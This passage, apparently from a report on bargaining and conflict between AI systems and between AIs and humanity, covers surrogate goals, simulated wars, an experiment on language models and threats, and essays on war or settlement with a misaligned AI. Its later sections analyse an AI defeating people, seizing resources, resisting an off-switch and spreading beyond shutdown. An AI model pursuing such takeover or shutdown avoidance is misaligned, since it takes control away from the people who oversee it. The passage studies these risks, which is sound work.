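Bob might also make more aggressive demands, since a breakdown no longer hurts him. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks it may be important to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal has a reason to limit its demands, because it stands to lose something if they provoke a threat. Bob lacks that reason if he sets the demands himself, knowing that the goal will protect him later.

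Developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center's example is a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

### Simulating the war

AIs could also agree to replace a real war with a simulated one, as cousin_it suggested in 2017. The Center mentions single combat, in which champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent for safe Pareto improvements.

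Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost A 10 and B 30. If they split the surplus equally, their average payoffs are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree** | 70 | 30 |
| **They fail to agree and fight** | 50 | 10 |
| **They fail to agree and simulate the war** | 60 | 40 |

The procedure has four steps.

1. Each side decides what to demand as if a breakdown would mean a real war.
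2. If the demands are compatible, the two sides make a deal and need no simulation.
3. If the demands are incompatible, each side's program checks whether the other is also willing to accept a simulation.
4. If both are willing, they run the simulation and the loser hands over the territory. Otherwise they fight.

Both sides prefer the simulation to a real war. But B now gets 40 on average if the talks fail and only 30 if they succeed, so it has a reason to demand too much. A's larger share of the deal came partly from B's fear of a destructive war. A will accept the simulation only if it can verify that B is making the same demands it would have made without the simulation, which readable code might allow.

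The Center has identified two conditions that an agent might impose on its counterpart. **Participation independence** requires the counterpart to demand what it would have demanded if the agent had refused to take part. **Foreknowledge independence** requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the agent would refuse. Suppose B demands 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to accept a simulation, but would have demanded only 50% from an opponent it knew would refuse. B would then satisfy the first condition but violate the second. The Center does not yet know which condition AIs would need to meet.

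The same method can remove the most destructive part of a threat. In another of the Center's examples, two agents bargain over the values of the AI that will succeed them. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to seize control without using the device, which may still do a great deal of damage.

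### A guarantee, and what it assumes

Agents that want to avoid a destructive outcome still have to agree on what replaces it. One agent might accept only a simulation that gives it a 60% chance of winning, while the other insists on even odds. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program names a set of replacements it would accept.

1. The programs work out what would happen if both players followed their original strategies.
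2. If the result is wasteful, each program lists outcomes that it would accept instead. Every outcome on the list must be at least as good for both players as the original result. The list can depend on how the other program makes its own.
3. If the lists overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they do not, the players follow their original strategies.

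DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to lose by adding a particular set of outcomes to its list. If both players add these outcomes, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each player's worse slot is worth 1 to that player. Each player is therefore guaranteed at least 1, which both can get by meeting in slot 3.

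The guarantee is weaker when the players are dividing a fixed amount. Suppose two AIs have 10 units to share, each insists on 7, and a fight would leave each of them with −5. An efficient deal can give all 10 units to either AI, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is zero. The guarantee therefore ensures only that each AI does no worse than if it had surrendered completely. This rules out the fight, but they may still waste all 10 units.

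The added outcomes are meant to avoid rewarding an opponent for causing a breakdown. They never give the opponent more than its lowest efficient payoff, unless it would have received more anyway. An opponent that can get only this much from a breakdown would do just as well by conceding everything, but if a player offered more, the opponent might hold out for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some players would have no reason to go beyond the guarantee, so it cannot be strengthened without further assumptions.

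The result relies on several assumptions:

- Both players know all the payoffs, and their programs can read each other exactly.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
- Each is certain that the other will not punish it for using a program that can renegotiate.
- Each is certain that if it adds the extra outcomes to its list, the other will not respond by removing outcomes from its own.
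- If both lists gain outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the shared rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is at least as good for both too.
- A player that expects to do equally well with or without the extra outcomes includes them.

The assumptions about punishment are open to doubt. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the method offers the extra outcomes unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests offering them only to programs that do not bargain harder in response, but has not yet confirmed that the proof works with this change. An AI that refuses to renegotiate might also demand more from any opponent willing to do so, without examining the details of that opponent's program.

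The Center is less worried about the assumption that players choose independently. In unpublished work, it found that the main argument seems to hold without it, although it has not checked this precisely.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could make language models respond to threats against a surrogate goal as they would to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, while in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

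They compared four methods on models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- **Prompting.** The researchers explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of the desired responses. In the simplest version, they took the model's own responses to ordinary threats and trained it to give them to surrogate threats.
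- **Three steps.** The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat in a second conversation and responded to the rewritten version in a third.
- **Three steps with trained translation.** This was the same, except that the researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in. They counted a method as successful if the model gave in to surrogate threats about as often as it originally had to the matching ordinary threats, so a method could succeed even if the model often gave in. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the original rates, the three-step method was a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. However, the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of its 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5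 often refused to rewrite the threats.

A model with a surrogate goal should not start protecting money from fires when nobody is making a threat. To check this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was slightly over 5 points for prompting when the models could reason before answering, about 9 for fine-tuning, and more than 10 for prompting without reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had smaller side effects.

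The three-step method also addresses a temptation like Bob's. A model that recognizes a surrogate threat may refuse because no real harm will follow. In this method, the model that decides sees only the ordinary threat.

In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them to resist the pointless ones. Other models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to prompt them to vary their behaviour for the test to be informative. These models are also several generations old, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024.

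The experiment tested only the target's side of the bargain. No threatener chose between an ordinary and a surrogate threat, so it is unclear whether real threateners would switch. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign. It is hard to say what the equivalent response would be if the other side had merely burned its money.

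Language models can also threaten each other. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents bargain over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven cars. They classified a message as a threat if an agent said it would worsen the other's position unless the other changed its demand. But traffic density alone determined what each side got if the talks failed (the disagreement point), so no threat could change it. An agent could threaten to raise its own demand, but this would only make a breakdown more likely.

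Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had agents play a repeated game in which each could attack or do nothing, and in some games let them send each other non-binding messages. Some agents used the messages to declare their dominance or justify striking first. Even so, fewer games ended in an attack with messages (42.5%) than without them (65%). The messages could also contain reassurances and promises, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of threats.

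### What people could get from a stronger AI

People may one day have to bargain with an AI that wants the same resources and could defeat them. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, thinks such an AI would be more likely to negotiate than to fight, because both sides usually lose more by fighting than by settling. Barnett argues that rational parties go to war mainly when they are unsure of each other's strength, cannot commit to a deal, or want something they cannot divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AI, and puts the chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction at around 5%, assuming AI transforms the world this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

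One critic accepts that a settlement may be likely but doubts that people would like its terms, because the AI would not accept less than it could get by defeating them. People could therefore obtain at most what the AI would lose in defeating them.

Suppose the AI would certainly win a war over 100 units of resources but would lose 2 units by fighting. It will then insist on at least 98, so people can get at most 2. If people would get nothing from a war and the two sides split the surplus of 2 equally, people get 1. If the AI has to break off the talks to attack, so that war is an outside option, people may get the full 2.

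Barnett has suggested that people might live well on a very small share of all resources. The critic answers that people would need a much larger share at first, when the AI has few resources beyond those on Earth. The critic estimates that housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take about 5% of the world's land, and agriculture now uses about a third. Early resources might also be especially valuable to an AI that wanted to expand into space, because the universe is expanding and any delay would reduce how much the AI could eventually reach.

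People could try to get better terms by making victory more damaging for the AI. The critic doubts that ordinary resistance would harm the AI much, because the AI could spread disease, poison water or destroy food supplies. People could also threaten to destroy resources that the AI wants, as a weak country might threaten to burn its own fields. But even setting off every nuclear weapon might not do enough damage to an AI that had already spread too widely for people to switch it off.

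Whether the AI would believe such a threat depends on what it was trying to take. People facing certain extermination would lose little more by destroying everything, so an AI planning to kill them all would have reason to believe it. But if the AI seized only a tenth of the world's farmland, a nuclear attack in response would probably hurt people more than the AI, because people need food and clean air and the AI doesn't. The threat might therefore deter extermination but not a series of smaller seizures.

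A settlement would also have to last. If the AI kept growing stronger, it would lose less each year by breaking its word. The critic suggests that people might keep a way to punish it, such as a device that would destroy resources if they lost control. The AI would then need to trust people not to use the device for extortion.

Even a settlement that prevented extinction could leave most people worse off than they are today. The critic therefore thinks the prospect of a settlement is a poor reason to hurry AI development, and that a 5% chance of extinction is already high.

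### Why AI and people might fight anyway

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AI. He considers AIs about as powerful as humanity. A vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain with people.

The two sides might disagree about who would win a war. If both are confident enough, no deal can satisfy both, as with the two players in Fearon's example who were each sure of victory. Goldstein gives reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would perform in a war, and there have been no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI could be more than a tool, and so feel certain of victory.

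AI is also likely to become more powerful over time, which could make people want to fight early. Suppose 100 units are at stake in each of two periods. A war destroys a fifth of the units still at stake, and the winner takes the rest. People have a 90% chance of winning now, but the AI will have a 90% chance in the second period. If people attack now, they get 0.9 × 160 = 144 units on average. If they wait, the AI will accept no less than 72 of the 100 units in the second period, which leaves people with at most 28. Even if the AI gives them everything in the first period, they end up with at most 128. The AI would promise them more in the second period, but they have no way to make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

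The AI could offer to limit its own growth or let people install an off-switch, but Goldstein notes that such concessions would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation. Readable code helps less between an AI and people than between two AIs, because people find it hard to interpret how modern AI systems work and have no code of their own to show in return.

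A war between people and an AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians or territory, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return for their own safety. If its data centres were inside human cities, people would also find it hard to attack it without killing other people.

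Goldstein suggests giving AIs more to lose. They might receive a territory, such as Antarctica. The two sides could also publish a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers, an idea adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for nuclear powers. AIs with property and contract rights could trade with people, and a war would cut off that trade. Because the AI would lose more in a war, people could also obtain more in a settlement.
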